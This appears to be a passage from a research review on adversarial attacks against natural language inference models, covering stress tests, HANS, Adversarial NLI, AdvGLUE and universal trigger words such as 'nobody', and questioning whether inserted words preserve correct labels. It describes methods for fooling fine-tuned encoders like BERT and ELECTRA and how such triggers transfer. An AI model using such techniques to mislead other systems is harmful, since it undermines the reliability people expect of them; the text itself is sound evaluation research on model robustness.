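Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018), in *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*, built the test sets that most resemble a trigger attack. They first read 100 errors that a leading recurrent network had made on MultiNLI's matched development set. Misleading word overlap was the likely cause of 29% of them. In these cases, either the sentences shared many words and the model wrongly predicted entailment, or they shared few and it missed an entailment. Negation words accounted for 13%, and 26% had no obvious cause. The researchers then built six tests for such problems.

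Three of the tests add a fixed phrase to every pair in the MultiNLI development set:

- For the *word overlap* test, they append "and true is true" to the hypothesis.
- For the *negation* test, they append "and false is not true" to the hypothesis.
- For the *length mismatch* test, they append "and true is true" five times to the premise.

The name "word overlap" is a little misleading, because the added phrase reduces the share of hypothesis words that also occur in the premise.

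Propositional logic justifies keeping the original labels. A statement T that is true in every situation adds no information, so "h and T" is true exactly when h is true. If the premise entails h, it also entails "h and T", and the same reasoning covers contradiction and neutral. Naik and colleagues checked with human annotators as well. The annotators' labels agreed with the original ones for 91% of word-overlap pairs and 85% of length-mismatch pairs, roughly the level of agreement on unmodified MultiNLI. They give no such figure for the negation phrase. (Other insertions can change the correct answer.)

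Like triggers, these phrases are fixed and appear in every input. But the researchers wrote them by hand rather than searching for harmful ones, and placed them at the end of the sentence.

The other three tests don't insert a fixed phrase:

- For *antonymy*, the researchers took a single sentence and replaced one adjective or noun with its opposite, which produced about 3,300 pairs that should all be contradictions.
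- For *numerical reasoning*, they took sentences from algebra problems and changed the numbers or added "more than" or "less than", which produced 7,596 pairs.
- For *spelling errors*, they swapped two neighbouring letters in one hypothesis word or replaced a letter with one beside it on the keyboard.

Naik and colleagues tested five recurrent networks and a simple model that adds up word vectors. In 2020, Aspillaga and colleagues ran the same tests on the large versions of BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet. (XLNet is a pretrained model of similar design that learns to predict words in varying orders.) The table gives accuracy in per cent, using the matched sets where there are two:

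| Model | Unmodified | Word overlap | Negation | Length mismatch | Spelling | Antonymy | Numerical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 90.0 | 64.3 | 59.0 | 87.5 | 85.3 | 63.9 | 64.9 |
| XLNet-large | 89.2 | 71.0 | 60.0 | 87.2 | 83.5 | 74.7 | 63.9 |
| BERT-large | 86.0 | 61.2 | 57.3 | 83.7 | 79.5 | 64.6 | 56.8 |
| Stacked recurrent network | 74.2 | 47.2 | 39.5 | 48.2 | 51.1 | 15.1 | 21.2 |
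| Same, with gated attention | 73.7 | 58.3 | 52.4 | 63.7 | 68.3 | 11.6 | 30.3 |
| One-layer network with attention | 71.3 | 53.7 | 49.5 | 48.6 | 66.6 | 36.4 | 30.2 |
| InferSent (one-layer network) | 70.3 | 50.0 | 46.8 | 58.7 | 58.3 | 14.4 | 28.8 |
| Basic recurrent network | 70.2 | 57.0 | 51.4 | 49.7 | 65.0 | 13.2 | 31.3 |
| Sum of word vectors | 63.5 | 53.6 | 43.7 | 48.0 | 60.3 | 6.3 | 30.3 |

Adding the tautology "and true is true" to the end of the hypothesis lowered RoBERTa-large's accuracy by 25.7 points, and the negation phrase lowered it by 31. By the formula above, the tautology flipped between 29% and 40% of the answers that RoBERTa had right. Five copies of it at the end of the premise lowered accuracy by only 2.5 points. BERT and XLNet show the same contrast between hypothesis and premise.

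Aspillaga and colleagues conclude that the pretrained models are more robust than the recurrent ones. This is clearly true for antonyms and for the length-mismatch test, where the basic recurrent network lost 20 points. For phrases added to the hypothesis, it depends on whether robustness is measured by final accuracy or by the size of the drop. With "and true is true" added, RoBERTa was more accurate than the basic network (64.3% against 57.0%) but lost more points (25.7 against 13.2). RoBERTa's higher starting score explains only part of its larger loss, because it also kept a smaller share of its advantage over the 33% that guessing would give (55% against 64%).

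The word "not" seems to reduce accuracy less than one might expect. Naik and colleagues had seen models predict contradiction when a hypothesis contained strong negation, so they expected more of these errors on the negation test. Instead, all six of their models wrongly predicted neutral more often. Most of the encoders' accuracy loss also occurs when the added phrase contains no negation. The negation phrase lowered accuracy more than "and true is true" did, by 5 points for RoBERTa, 4 for BERT and 11 for XLNet.

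### Which way the errors go, and why repetition helps

Naik and colleagues found that about a third of each model's errors on unmodified pairs came from wrongly choosing neutral. When they added "and true is true" for their word-overlap test, that share rose to 43% for the stacked network and to between 74% and 86% for the other five models. They infer that the models treat shared words as strong evidence for entailment and default to neutral when new words lower the proportion of shared words.

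Aspillaga and colleagues report that BERT and XLNet both predicted neutral when the answer was entailment. On the negation test the rates were 93% for BERT and 91% for XLNet, and on the word-overlap test they were 83% and 61%. RoBERTa instead predicted entailment when the answer was neutral, at rates of 85% on the negation test and 89% on the word-overlap test.

The paper doesn't state what these are percentages of, but they are probably shares of the pairs with the given correct label. If so, BERT labeled almost every entailment pair neutral once "and false is not true" was added at the end. The percentages can't all be shares of a model's errors, because 93% of BERT's errors would be nearly 40% of the test set, and no label covers more than 35.4% of it.

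The reversal in RoBERTa is hard to explain, because RoBERTa and BERT have nearly the same architecture and were trained on the same NLI data, and the phrase dilutes the word overlap equally for both. Mixing up the entailment and neutral labels when analyzing RoBERTa's predictions would produce exactly this pattern. The numerical test shows a similar reversal, in which XLNet does best on entailment (90%) and RoBERTa does best on neutral (89%). The paper doesn't include enough information to determine whether the labels were mixed up, so the reversal needs to be replicated before anyone bases a theory on it. A mix-up confined to the error analysis would not affect the accuracies in the table.

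Aspillaga and colleagues also varied the number of times they added "and true is true", from one to five. Adding it to the premise made little difference to XLNet's accuracy, however many copies they used. Adding one copy to the hypothesis lowered accuracy by almost 20 points, but accuracy rose with each further copy and at five was almost back to its level on unmodified pairs. They plot these results only for XLNet and report that the other models behaved similarly.

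This result counts against the overlap explanation, at least for encoders. Five copies dilute the overlap between the sentences far more than one copy does, so they should do more harm if that explanation is right. The result also suggests that neither the strangeness of the ending nor its length is enough to cause the errors. A repeated phrase may be easier for the model to treat as noise, whereas a single "and true is true" may look like a claim that the premise has to support. Neither study tests this or includes random phrases of the same length, which would help narrow down the cause.

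A model's accuracy on one phrase may also be a poor predictor of its accuracy on others. Naik and colleagues retrained the basic recurrent network with "and false is not true" added to a copy of every training example. Its accuracy on the negation test rose from 51.4% to 68.9%, close to its accuracy on clean pairs. When the test used "green is not red" instead, the retrained network scored 49.0%.

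### HANS: shared words without entailment

A model that relies on shared words should also make the opposite mistake and predict entailment whenever the premise contains all the words of the hypothesis. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built a test set called HANS to detect this. It contains no inserted words. The researchers generated 30,000 new sentence pairs from 30 templates, covering three rules of thumb that a model might have learned:

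- A premise entails any hypothesis made from its words. This fails for "The doctor was paid by the actor" and "The doctor paid the actor".
- A premise entails any unbroken stretch of its words. This fails for "The doctor near the actor danced" and "The actor danced".
- A premise entails any complete clause or phrase within it. This fails for "If the artist slept, the actor ran" and "The artist slept".

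For each rule, half the pairs are entailments, where the rule gives the right answer, and half are not. HANS has only two labels, entailment and non-entailment, so predictions of neutral or contradiction both count as non-entailment, and random guessing gives 50% accuracy.

McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base on MultiNLI, where it reached 84%. On HANS its accuracy, in per cent, was:

| Rule | Entailment pairs | Non-entailment pairs |
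|---|---|---|
| Any words from the premise | 95 | 16 |
| Any unbroken stretch | 99 | 4 |
| Any complete clause or phrase | 98 | 16 |

The six figures average about 55%, close to the score from random guessing, but the split by label shows that the model predicted entailment almost every time. It got every pair wrong in which the hypothesis only swaps the subject and object, as in "The senators mentioned the artist" and "The artist mentioned the senators". It got about half the pairs right in which the premise has a word such as "if" or "unless" before the repeated clause.

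The training data contains few examples that would teach a model not to rely on these rules. In MultiNLI's training set, McCoy and colleagues found 2,158 pairs where the first rule gives the right answer and 261 where it fails.

HANS is harder for people than MultiNLI is, but people don't fail in the same way as models. Three linguists scored 97%. Crowd workers scored 76%, counting only the roughly half who passed simple control questions, and their accuracy was similar on entailment (75%) and non-entailment (77%).

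More recently, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, fine-tuned base-sized encoders on MultiNLI with three random seeds each. RoBERTa-base averaged 74.5% on HANS. BERT-base averaged about 52.4%, going by the 12.58-point gain they report for a corrected version. If RoBERTa gets nearly all the entailment pairs right, as BERT does, it must also get about half of the non-entailment pairs right. RoBERTa's different pretraining brings a large improvement over BERT, but its score is still far below the linguists'.

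### Adversarial NLI: people writing against a model

In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) had crowd workers look for a model's weaknesses. Each worker received a short passage as the premise and a target label, then tried to write a hypothesis that fitted the label but that the model would misclassify. The worker saw the model's probabilities after each attempt and could try again, up to 5 times in the first round and 10 in later rounds. Two other people then checked each successful hypothesis, and a third settled disagreements.

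For example, one premise is a news report about a motorcyclist who hit a lamppost, and the hypothesis is "The Lamppost was stationary." The hypothesis follows from ordinary knowledge about lampposts, but the model predicted neutral. In a sample the researchers analysed, 58% of the pairs required outside facts or knowledge of this sort. None of the pairs in the data set depends on inserting a fixed word.

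After each round, the researchers trained a stronger model on the new examples and had workers attack that one. The first target was BERT-large, trained on SNLI and MultiNLI. The second and third were groups of RoBERTa models, trained additionally on fact-checking data and on the earlier rounds. The table gives test accuracy in per cent:

| Model and training data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
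| BERT, SNLI and MultiNLI | 0.0 | 28.9 | 28.8 |
| RoBERTa, SNLI and MultiNLI | 47.6 | 25.4 | 22.1 |
| BERT, all data including the three rounds | 57.4 | 48.3 | 43.5 |
| XLNet, all data including the three rounds | 67.6 | 50.7 | 48.3 |
| RoBERTa, all data including the three rounds | 73.8 | 48.9 | 44.4 |

BERT scored zero in round 1 because Nie and colleagues built the test set entirely from examples that the same model had got wrong. Only 18.3% of all the hypotheses that workers wrote in that round were confirmed errors, and the share was 8.1% and 8.6% in the next two rounds. The low scores do carry over between models, since BERT got only 29% of the examples in rounds 2 and 3 right, although workers had written them against RoBERTa.

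Over all three rounds, the model disagreed with the writer on 18.5% of hypotheses, but human checkers confirmed a model error in only 9.5%. About half of the apparent successes could therefore have been the writer's mistakes or doubtful cases. An automatic attack without a human check has no way to exclude these.

Improved scores after training on the new data don't necessarily reflect better inference. Nie and colleagues also trained RoBERTa on all the data with the premises removed. It scored 49.7%, 46.3% and 42.8% on the three rounds, so seeing the premise added less than 3 points in rounds 2 and 3. The researchers take this as a sign that the test sets are difficult, but most of RoBERTa's gain in those rounds could also come from patterns in how workers worded the hypotheses.

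Nie and colleagues ran the stress tests independently, tuning settings on each test's own development data. RoBERTa trained without Adversarial NLI scored 67.9% on word overlap, 61.9% on negation and 88.0% on length mismatch. These figures are within 4 points of Aspillaga and colleagues' and confirm that inserted phrases such as "and true is true" do harm mainly in the hypothesis. Adding Adversarial NLI's human-written attacks to the training data raised accuracy on numerical reasoning from 62.1% to 80.6%. It barely changed accuracy on negation (61.9% to 62.2%) or word overlap (67.9% to 67.4%), although Nie and colleagues write that it also appears useful for these two tests.

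Adversarial NLI remains difficult for encoders that have not trained on it. Ravuru and Srivastava fine-tuned RoBERTa-base on MultiNLI with a correction for known shortcuts, and it scored 31.8%, 27.4% and 29.8% on the three rounds of Adversarial NLI, slightly below the 33% expected from guessing. The same model scored 78.0% on HANS, so doing fairly well on one adversarial test set does not guarantee doing well on another.

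### AdvGLUE: a filtered collection of attacks

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial GLUE*, applied 14 attack methods to five of the tasks in GLUE and collected the successful examples in a benchmark called AdvGLUE. The MultiNLI part has 1,864 pairs, which they made in several ways:

| Kind of change | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Typing errors in important words | 402 |
| Added distractions | 386 |
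| Other word substitutions, including TextFooler and BERT-Attack | 472 |
| Rewritten sentence structure | 217 |
| Numerical reasoning pairs from the stress tests | 194 |
| Pairs from Adversarial NLI | 193 |

Only the added distractions, about a fifth of the total, resemble trigger insertion. They are the stress-test phrases and randomly generated web addresses and user names. Wang and colleagues add "and true is true", repeated five times, to the hypothesis, whereas Naik and colleagues added it to the premise.

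For the automatic word-level attacks, the researchers generated examples against BERT, a RoBERTa model and a group of RoBERTa models. They kept an example only if it fooled all three and changed no more than 15% of the words. Five people then labelled each remaining example, which stayed in the benchmark if at least four agreed on the original label. Only about 10% of the generated examples met that standard. The rest had changed the meaning or confused the human readers too, which casts doubt on high success rates for automatic attacks whose examples nobody checked by hand.

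ELECTRA-large averaged 93.16 on the ordinary GLUE tasks and 41.69 on AdvGLUE. The researchers did not use it to filter the attacks, so its errors show that the attacks transfer to an encoder with different pretraining. However, the averages cover several tasks, so they aren't results for NLI alone. The 51-point gap also doesn't measure how often a typical attack succeeds, because the researchers had already removed the attacks that failed on the three encoders they used for filtering.

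## When an inserted word changes the correct answer

AdvGLUE's annotators rejected most of the attacked examples they read. Wallace and colleagues and Verma and Agarwal, who put trigger words in front of SNLI hypotheses, report no comparable check by human readers. They score the model against the label that each pair had before the insertion. Treating every flipped prediction as a fault of the model then depends on this argument:

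1. The inserted word leaves the relation between the premise and the hypothesis as it was.
2. A competent reader would therefore still give the old label.
3. So the new prediction is an error.

Researchers call the condition in step 1 label preservation. Verma and Agarwal print one attacked pair for each label, with ELECTRA-small's new prediction:

| Premise | Hypothesis with trigger | Label before | Prediction after |
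|---|---|---|---|
| A woman in a purple shirt buying food from a street vendor. | **nobody** a woman makes a purchase from a vendor outside. | Entailment | Contradiction |
| A youth is kicking a soccer ball in an empty brick area. | **cats** a funny human kicking. | Neutral | Contradiction |
| A person dressed in red and black outside a cracked wall. | **anxiously** a person in red and black falling through the ionosphere. | Contradiction | Neutral |

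The argument works for "anxiously". Someone standing outside a wall is not falling through the ionosphere, in any mood, so the model is wrong.

The assumption that the original label still holds looks weak when the inserted word is "nobody". Many readers would take the garbled sentence to mean that nobody bought anything, which the premise contradicts. On that reading, the model's new answer is correct and the original label is wrong.

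"Cats" has no grammatical role in its sentence. A reader who skips it will still answer neutral, but one who takes it to mean that there are cats in the scene might point to the word "empty" and answer contradiction, as the model did.

### What added content does to each label

Suppose the inserted word adds a claim x to the hypothesis h, so that the hypothesis now asserts "h and x". If the premise entails h, then h is true in every situation where the premise is true. If the premise contradicts h, then h is true in none of those situations. If the pair is neutral, h is true in some of them and false in others.

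"h and x" is true only where both parts are true, so adding x can only reduce the number of situations in which the hypothesis holds. A contradicted hypothesis already held in none, so it stays contradicted. An entailed hypothesis can lose some of its situations and become neutral, or lose all of them and become a contradiction. A neutral one can stay neutral or become a contradiction, but it can't become entailed. The correct label for "h and x" is therefore:

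| | Premise entails x | x is neutral | Premise contradicts x |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Premise entails h** | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
| **h is neutral** | Neutral | Usually neutral | Contradiction |
| **Premise contradicts h** | Contradiction | Contradiction | Contradiction |

The middle cell includes "usually" because two claims that are each neutral can contradict the premise when combined. For example, if the premise is that exactly one of Anna and Beth is standing, "Anna is standing" and "Beth is standing" are each neutral, but "Anna and Beth are standing" is a contradiction.

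In *NLI under the Microscope*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2025) use almost the same rules, without that exception, to check whether large language models are consistent. They split each hypothesis into single facts. For example, one premise describes a father and daughter riding a lawn mower, with the hypothesis "two men cut grass by hand". The premise entails that there are two people and that they are cutting grass, but it contradicts the claim that both are men, so the whole hypothesis is a contradiction. They also had six language models label the separate facts for 1,000 SNLI pairs, then combined the answers using the rules. The combined label matched the SNLI label for 75% to 85% of pairs, which was 2 to 9 percentage points lower than for the models' direct answers. The gap may come from the models' mistakes about single facts rather than from the rules.

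The trigger "sad" can change the correct answer, which affects how attack results should be interpreted. If a premise says that a man is playing a guitar and doesn't mention his mood, it entails "a man is playing an instrument" but not that a sad man is. Wallace and colleagues' decomposable attention model labelled 94.19% of entailment pairs neutral and 5.31% contradiction when "sad" was added to the front of the hypothesis. A careful reader who took "sad" as part of the claim might give similar answers, since most photo captions don't mention anyone's sadness.

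The 2019 triggers were most effective where added content can change the correct answer. On neutral pairs, "nobody" led the same model to predict contradiction 91.54% of the time, and "sleeps" did so 85.06% of the time. Contradiction pairs, whose label added content can't change, were much harder to flip. The word-overlap bias that Wallace and colleagues suspect may explain this, as may a learned association between certain words and labels. But scoring against the original labels overstates the damage mainly on entailment and neutral pairs, where the reported damage is greatest.

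Contradiction pairs therefore give the clearest measure of error. Of the listed words, "impress" hurt the decomposable attention model most, lowering its accuracy on these pairs from 84.80% to 63.79%. Contradiction is the right answer whether a reader ignores "impress" or treats it as an extra claim, so the 21-point drop reflects real errors.

### Negation, scope and missing grammar

The table above doesn't apply to words like "nobody", because they negate content instead of adding it. If the insertion turns h into "not h", entailment becomes contradiction, contradiction becomes entailment, and neutral stays neutral.

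*MonaLog* (2019) describes an inference system that generates contradictions similarly, by replacing "some" at the start of a sentence with "no". Putting "nobody" in front of "a woman makes a purchase" gives a less clear sentence because "a woman" is still there. The reader has to guess whether it means "no woman makes a purchase" or the stronger "nobody makes a purchase".

The choice matters for neutral pairs. Suppose the premise is "a man is buying food" and the hypothesis is "a tall man is buying food." Denying the hypothesis leaves the pair neutral, but "nobody is buying food" contradicts the premise. So the contradiction label is defensible for some of the neutral pairs that "nobody" turned into contradictions, but probably not for all 91.54%.

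Contradiction pairs would provide a good test. If a model interprets "nobody" as a denial, inserting the word should change many of its predictions to entailment, but if it merely associates the word with contradiction, they should stay the same. Wallace and colleagues don't report the effect of "nobody" on these pairs.

Negation also matters when it is already in the hypothesis. *HELP* (2019), a data set for testing this kind of reasoning, uses the standard rules that a modifier narrows a description, as "happily dancing" narrows "dancing", and that negation reverses the direction of inference. The premise "The boys are dancing" contradicts "No boys are dancing", but it leaves "No boys are dancing joyously" open. Inserting a modifier inside the scope of a negation can thus change the correct label from contradiction to neutral. The word "all" has a related effect. *NatLogAttack* (2023),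 which uses logical relations between words to build attacks on NLI models, gives the example that "All the kids run" entails "All the boys run", although "boys" is narrower than "kids". A trigger at the very front of the hypothesis usually falls outside the scope of such words, so the table is more reliable for triggers there than for insertions in mid-sentence.

Pavlick and Callison-Burch (2016), in *Most babies are little and most problems are huge*, found that adjectives don't always restrict the nouns they modify, and that whether they do depends on context and common sense. For example, "little" adds almost nothing to "baby". A reader who learns that there is a baby in the room will probably accept that there is a little baby in the room, so the pair is still an entailment after "little" is inserted into the hypothesis.

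Many insertions have no clear reading. "Championship a man is outdoors" isn't an English sentence, and the grammar doesn't settle whether "championship" is a claim about the scene, a heading or a typing error. The example has a correct label only if readers are told how to treat the extra word. If they are told to ignore it, the original label is still correct and every changed prediction is an error. That is a reasonable standard for software that has to handle messy text, but researchers who rely on it should state it.

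### Attacks on a claim-checking model

Atanasova, Wright and Augenstein (2020) addressed this problem directly in *Generating Label Cohesive and Well-Formed Adversarial Claims*. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base on FEVER, a data set that pairs claims with evidence, to predict whether the evidence supports the claim, refutes it or doesn't give enough information. These labels correspond closely to entailment, contradiction and neutral.

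The researchers began with the 2019 trigger search, putting a single word in front of each claim. Eight of the 18 strongest triggers (the top three for each of the six possible changes of label) were negation words such as "nothing", "nobody" and "neither". If the evidence supports a claim, it usually refutes the negated claim, so they suspected that these triggers worked partly by reversing the claim's meaning.

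They then added a second objective to the search. A RoBERTa-large model, fine-tuned to rate the similarity of two sentences from 0 to 5, compared each claim before and after the insertion. They now searched for words that both fooled the claim checker and kept the similarity high, weighting the first objective at 0.6 and the second at 0.4.

The table shows averages over the ten best triggers for each change. F1 combines precision and recall into one score from 0 to 1, and a lower F1 means a stronger attack.

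| Correct label → target | F1, no trigger | F1, original search | F1, with similarity | Similarity, original search | Similarity, with objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supports → refutes | 0.938 | 0.060 | 0.702 | 4.27 | 4.63 |
| Supports → not enough information | 0.938 | 0.611 | 0.717 | 4.50 | 4.72 |
| Refutes → supports | 0.846 | 0.749 | 0.778 | 4.74 | 4.81 |
| Refutes → not enough information | 0.846 | 0.715 | 0.779 | 4.80 | 4.86 |
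| Not enough information → refutes | 0.817 | 0.685 | 0.780 | 4.38 | 4.89 |
| Not enough information → supports | 0.817 | 0.793 | 0.821 | 4.83 | 4.80 |
| All | 0.866 | 0.602 | 0.763 | 4.59 | 4.79 |

(Without a trigger, the similarity model gives about 5.14, slightly above the top of its own scale.)

The attack from "supports" to "refutes" was by far the strongest, but it lost most of its strength once the search took similarity into account. What remained came largely from one doubtful word, "never", which was the best trigger in the new search with an F1 of 0.048. The next best was "every", with 0.637. If the average covers ten words, leaving out "never" raises it from 0.702 to about 0.775. "Never" has a similarity score of 4.27, no better than the negation words it was meant to replace, but the search only weighs similarity against attack strength, so it can still select a word that does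 enough damage.

The similarity score also doesn't reliably indicate whether a trigger changes the correct label. "Only" was the strongest trigger in the original search, with an F1 of 0.014, and it can easily make a supported claim false. For example, Cyprus is a major tourist destination, but it isn't the only one. But the similarity score for "only" was 4.63, the same as the average for the corresponding triggers after the researchers added the objective.

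Changed labels may not account for all of the lost strength. Penalising dissimilar words also leaves the search with fewer options, and may have excluded some triggers that didn't change the correct label. Human labels for the claims with inserted words could distinguish between these explanations, but Atanasova and colleagues collected labels only for a different set of claims.

The researchers generated those claims with GPT-2, which they fine-tuned to write a claim from a piece of evidence and five trigger words. They kept a claim if it contained at least one of the triggers and an NLI model trained on SNLI assigned it the intended label. This filter is a weak point because SNLI models are themselves sensitive to trigger words. The claims are mostly readable, but some are odd, such as "Uganda is against the African Great Lakes region."

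Two annotators labelled 156 claims written with triggers from each search, and a third person settled disagreements. The claims reached an F1 of 56.6 out of 100 with the original triggers and 60.7 with the similarity-constrained ones, scored against the label that GPT-2 was supposed to produce. The new objective helped a little, but a large share of the claims still had the wrong label. The annotators also often disagreed about the labels, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.38, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

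The claim checker's F1 fell from 0.866 on the original FEVER claims to 0.534 on the first set and 0.635 on the second. The triggers may account for only part of these drops, because machine-written claims could be harder for the model even without triggers. The researchers report no results on GPT-2 claims written without them.

### Ways to keep the label fixed

The surest way to keep the correct label unchanged is to insert a statement that is true by logic alone. Naik and colleagues added tautologies such as "and true is true" rather than distracting sentences, a common attack on question-answering systems, because distracting sentences can change the label in NLI. They worried mainly that people don't normally say such things, so readers might look for a hidden point and find the task harder, but their annotators mostly coped. Testing with a tautology shows how a model handles one harmless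 phrase, but gives little evidence of how it handles inserted words such as "cats" or "championship".

Similarity constraints allow many more words but give less assurance that the correct answer stays the same. *BERT is Robust!* (2021) makes a related criticism of attacks that take replacement words from a masked language model, arguing that a word can fit its context perfectly without preserving the meaning. Human ratings of similarity can also miss changes in meaning. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) argues that people may call two sentences similar because they differ by only a few words, and proposes asking explicitly whether the change preserves the meaning. This objection applies fully to trigger attacks, which always change only one or a few words.

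For NLI, the relevant question is whether an inserted word changes the correct label, not whether it changes the sentence's meaning. For example, "anxiously" changes the meaning of the sentence about the ionosphere but leaves the label the same. The most direct approach is therefore to show people the attacked pair and ask them to label it.

Research on sentiment analysis suggests that relabelling would make a large difference. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023) surveyed 378 adults, who gave the original label to 71.86% of texts altered by word-level attacks and to 88.78% of unaltered texts. The second figure is needed as a baseline because people disagree with some labels even in unaltered texts. Four of the nine attacks showed no significant difference from the originals, but for each of the other five, human readers would give more than a quarter of the altered texts a different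 label.

Attacks written by people can also change the correct label. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), people who replaced words by hand flipped the classifier's prediction about half the time, but independent annotators found that only 58% of those successes kept the intended sentiment. *Elephant in the Room* (2020), which lists preserving the original label among the requirements for a good adversarial example, found that most of the attacks it tested fooled classifiers without properly meeting that requirement. All of this evidence concerns replaced words or other edits to individual texts, so the percentages don't carry over to triggers in NLI. I would expect "nobody" to change the correct label more often than "anxiously", but that is a guess based on the logic above.

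Another way to avoid this problem is to replace the whole hypothesis with a string that no premise could entail. The original label then doesn't need to remain correct, and any prediction of entailment is an error. The method can reveal only this kind of error.

### One word against every premise

Even if the correct label is doubtful, the original argument can still be defended. The premise is supposed to decide the answer, so a model that gives nearly the same answer whatever the premise is isn't doing inference. *Don't Take the Premise for Granted* (2019) makes the general point that a model can do well on a data set without identifying whether the premise entails the hypothesis, because the hypotheses alone contain clues. Singla and colleagues' search, which found highly damaging triggers for entailment pairs without using the premises, also supports this view.

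How much the reply establishes depends on the inserted word. Denying an entailed hypothesis always contradicts the premise, so a perfect reader who took "nobody" as a denial would label every entailment pair a contradiction. The decomposable attention model's 99.43% contradiction rate on these pairs therefore doesn't show that it ignores the premise. The figure becomes suspicious only when compared with the 91.54% rate for neutral pairs, many of which should have stayed neutral.

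A similar check is possible for "sad". A premise about a weeping child should still entail some hypotheses after "sad" is inserted, and one about laughing friends should contradict some. If the model also answered neutral for these pairs, it would be following the word rather than the premise. We can't tell from the overall figure of 94.19% whether this happened, because such premises may be rare.

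The reply supports the claim that one word can outweigh almost everything else in the input, which is a defect even when the model's answer is right. But the fall in accuracy from 89% to 0.15% measures how sensitive the model is to the word, not how many errors it makes, because an unknown share of the new answers is correct.

Changing the premise instead of the hypothesis would avoid most of the dispute. For example, the premise "The vendors outside have no customers, and nobody is buying anything" entails the grammatical hypothesis "Nobody makes a purchase from a vendor outside." If the model still predicts contradiction, it is wrong under any reading of the hypothesis.

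## How far trigger attacks fool fine-tuned encoders

In 2024, Verma and Agarwal ran the most direct test of single trigger words on a fine-tuned encoder. They searched for triggers on ESIM, the recurrent network from the 2019 experiment, and put them in front of hypotheses given to ELECTRA-small. The search used nothing from ELECTRA, so this is a transferred attack. They chose this design because outsiders can rarely read the gradients of a model in use.

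They drew about 1,000 SNLI development pairs per label and ran the model on them three times: unchanged, with triggers, and with randomly chosen words in the same position. The random words supply the control that the 2019 experiment lacked. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and its last row is the plain average of the three labels:

| Correct label | Unmodified | Random word | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
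| Entailment | 90.2 | 71.2 | 25.8 |
| Neutral | 86.7 | 84.0 | 25.8 |
| Contradiction | 91.1 | 91.6 | 83.6 |
| Average | 89.3 | 82.3 | 45.1 |

The triggers lowered the model's score by 44 points on average, and random words lowered it by 7. Most of the drop therefore comes from the choice of words rather than from inserting an extra word.

Random words account for 19 of the 64 points lost on entailment pairs, or about 30%, but less than 3 of the 61 points lost on neutral pairs. Verma and Agarwal call the influence of random words minimal. That is fair for the other two labels but understates the effect on entailment, where inserting a word like "diners" or "hands" removed about a fifth of the model's correct answers.

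These accuracies also limit what the attack success rate can be, if it counts only pairs the model got right without a trigger. The published percentages in all three runs are consistent with totals of 993 entailment, 955 neutral and 996 contradiction pairs. ELECTRA-small got 896 of the entailment pairs right without a trigger and 256 with one. Depending on how many of those 256 it had previously got wrong, the triggers turned between 71% and 82% of its correct entailment answers into wrong ones. The same calculation gives 70% to 86% for neutral pairs and 8% to 18% for contradiction pairs.

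### Where the wrong answers go

Verma and Agarwal also report which labels the model predicted, in per cent of the pairs in each row:

| Correct label | Inserted word | Predicted entailment | Predicted neutral | Predicted contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | none | 90.2 | 7.7 | 2.1 |
| | random | 71.2 | 21.9 | 7.0 |
| | trigger | 25.8 | 32.9 | 41.3 |
| Neutral | none | 7.3 | 86.7 | 6.0 |
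| | random | 6.0 | 84.0 | 10.1 |
| | trigger | 0.6 | 25.8 | 73.6 |
| Contradiction | none | 1.3 | 7.6 | 91.1 |
| | random | 1.4 | 7.0 | 91.6 |
| | trigger | 0.6 | 15.8 | 83.6 |

Triggers made the model predict entailment less often for all three labels. Averaged over the labels, the share of entailment predictions fell from 33% to 9%, while the share of contradiction predictions doubled from 33% to 66%. (Each label had its own triggers, so no single word produced this overall shift.)

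Random words mostly changed predictions on entailment pairs to neutral. A careful reader who took "diners" as a claim about the scene would also choose neutral. The results on contradiction pairs fit this reading, because added content can't change their label and random words didn't make predictions on them worse. But a model that lowers its entailment score for any input with an unfamiliar word would produce the same pattern, since contradiction pairs already get a low entailment score.

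The 74% of neutral pairs that the model called contradictions are hard to interpret because nobody relabelled the pairs after the insertion. The contradiction pairs are safer evidence because the extra words leave the correct answer unchanged. The model got 833 of them right with words such as "joyously", "celebrating" and "anxiously" in front, against 912 with random words. That gap of 79 pairs is too large to be sampling noise, but it is a much smaller failure than the headline figures suggest.

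### Transfer from older models

Compared with the models in the 2019 experiment, ELECTRA-small held up better on entailment. The next table shows average accuracy under attack, in per cent. The first three rows come from the five words per label that Wallace and colleagues list, and the last from Verma and Agarwal's triggers:

| Model | Words found on | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
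| ESIM | this model and the next | 0.8 | 3.8 | 78.3 |
| Decomposable attention | this model and ESIM | 0.5 | 16.0 | 66.6 |
| Decomposable attention with ELMo | the two models above | 0.6 | 19.0 | 65.8 |
| ELECTRA-small | ESIM | 25.8 | 25.8 | 83.6 |

The ELMo model kept almost none of its entailment accuracy, while ELECTRA-small kept more than a quarter. Weak trigger words probably don't explain ELECTRA-small's higher accuracy, because Singla and colleagues found that "nobody" and "no", the two entailment triggers that Verma and Agarwal print, each leave ESIM with about 0.1% accuracy. ELECTRA-small differs from ESIM in architecture, pretraining and tokens, and any of these differences could make the triggers transfer less well.

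ELECTRA-small's true worst case under trigger attacks is somewhere between zero and the transferred result of 25.8%. A thorough search on ELECTRA-small itself would consider every word in the vocabulary, including "nobody", so the best trigger it found would do at least as much damage as the best transferred word.

On another task, sentiment analysis, Song and colleagues found that triggers transferred unevenly from a recurrent network to a fine-tuned BERT. Phrases optimised against the recurrent network lowered BERT's accuracy from above 91% on both positive and negative reviews, by 14 points on the positive ones and 51 on the negative ones. Triggers optimised against BERT lowered the recurrent network's accuracy by 41 points on positive reviews and 25 on negative ones, so neither direction of transfer was consistently easier.

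### How far the ELECTRA result generalises

The trigger word "nobody" may affect DeBERTa-v3-large differently from ELECTRA-small. DeBERTa-v3-large is many times bigger and scores five points higher on SNLI, and Verma and Agarwal tested only one training run on one data set.

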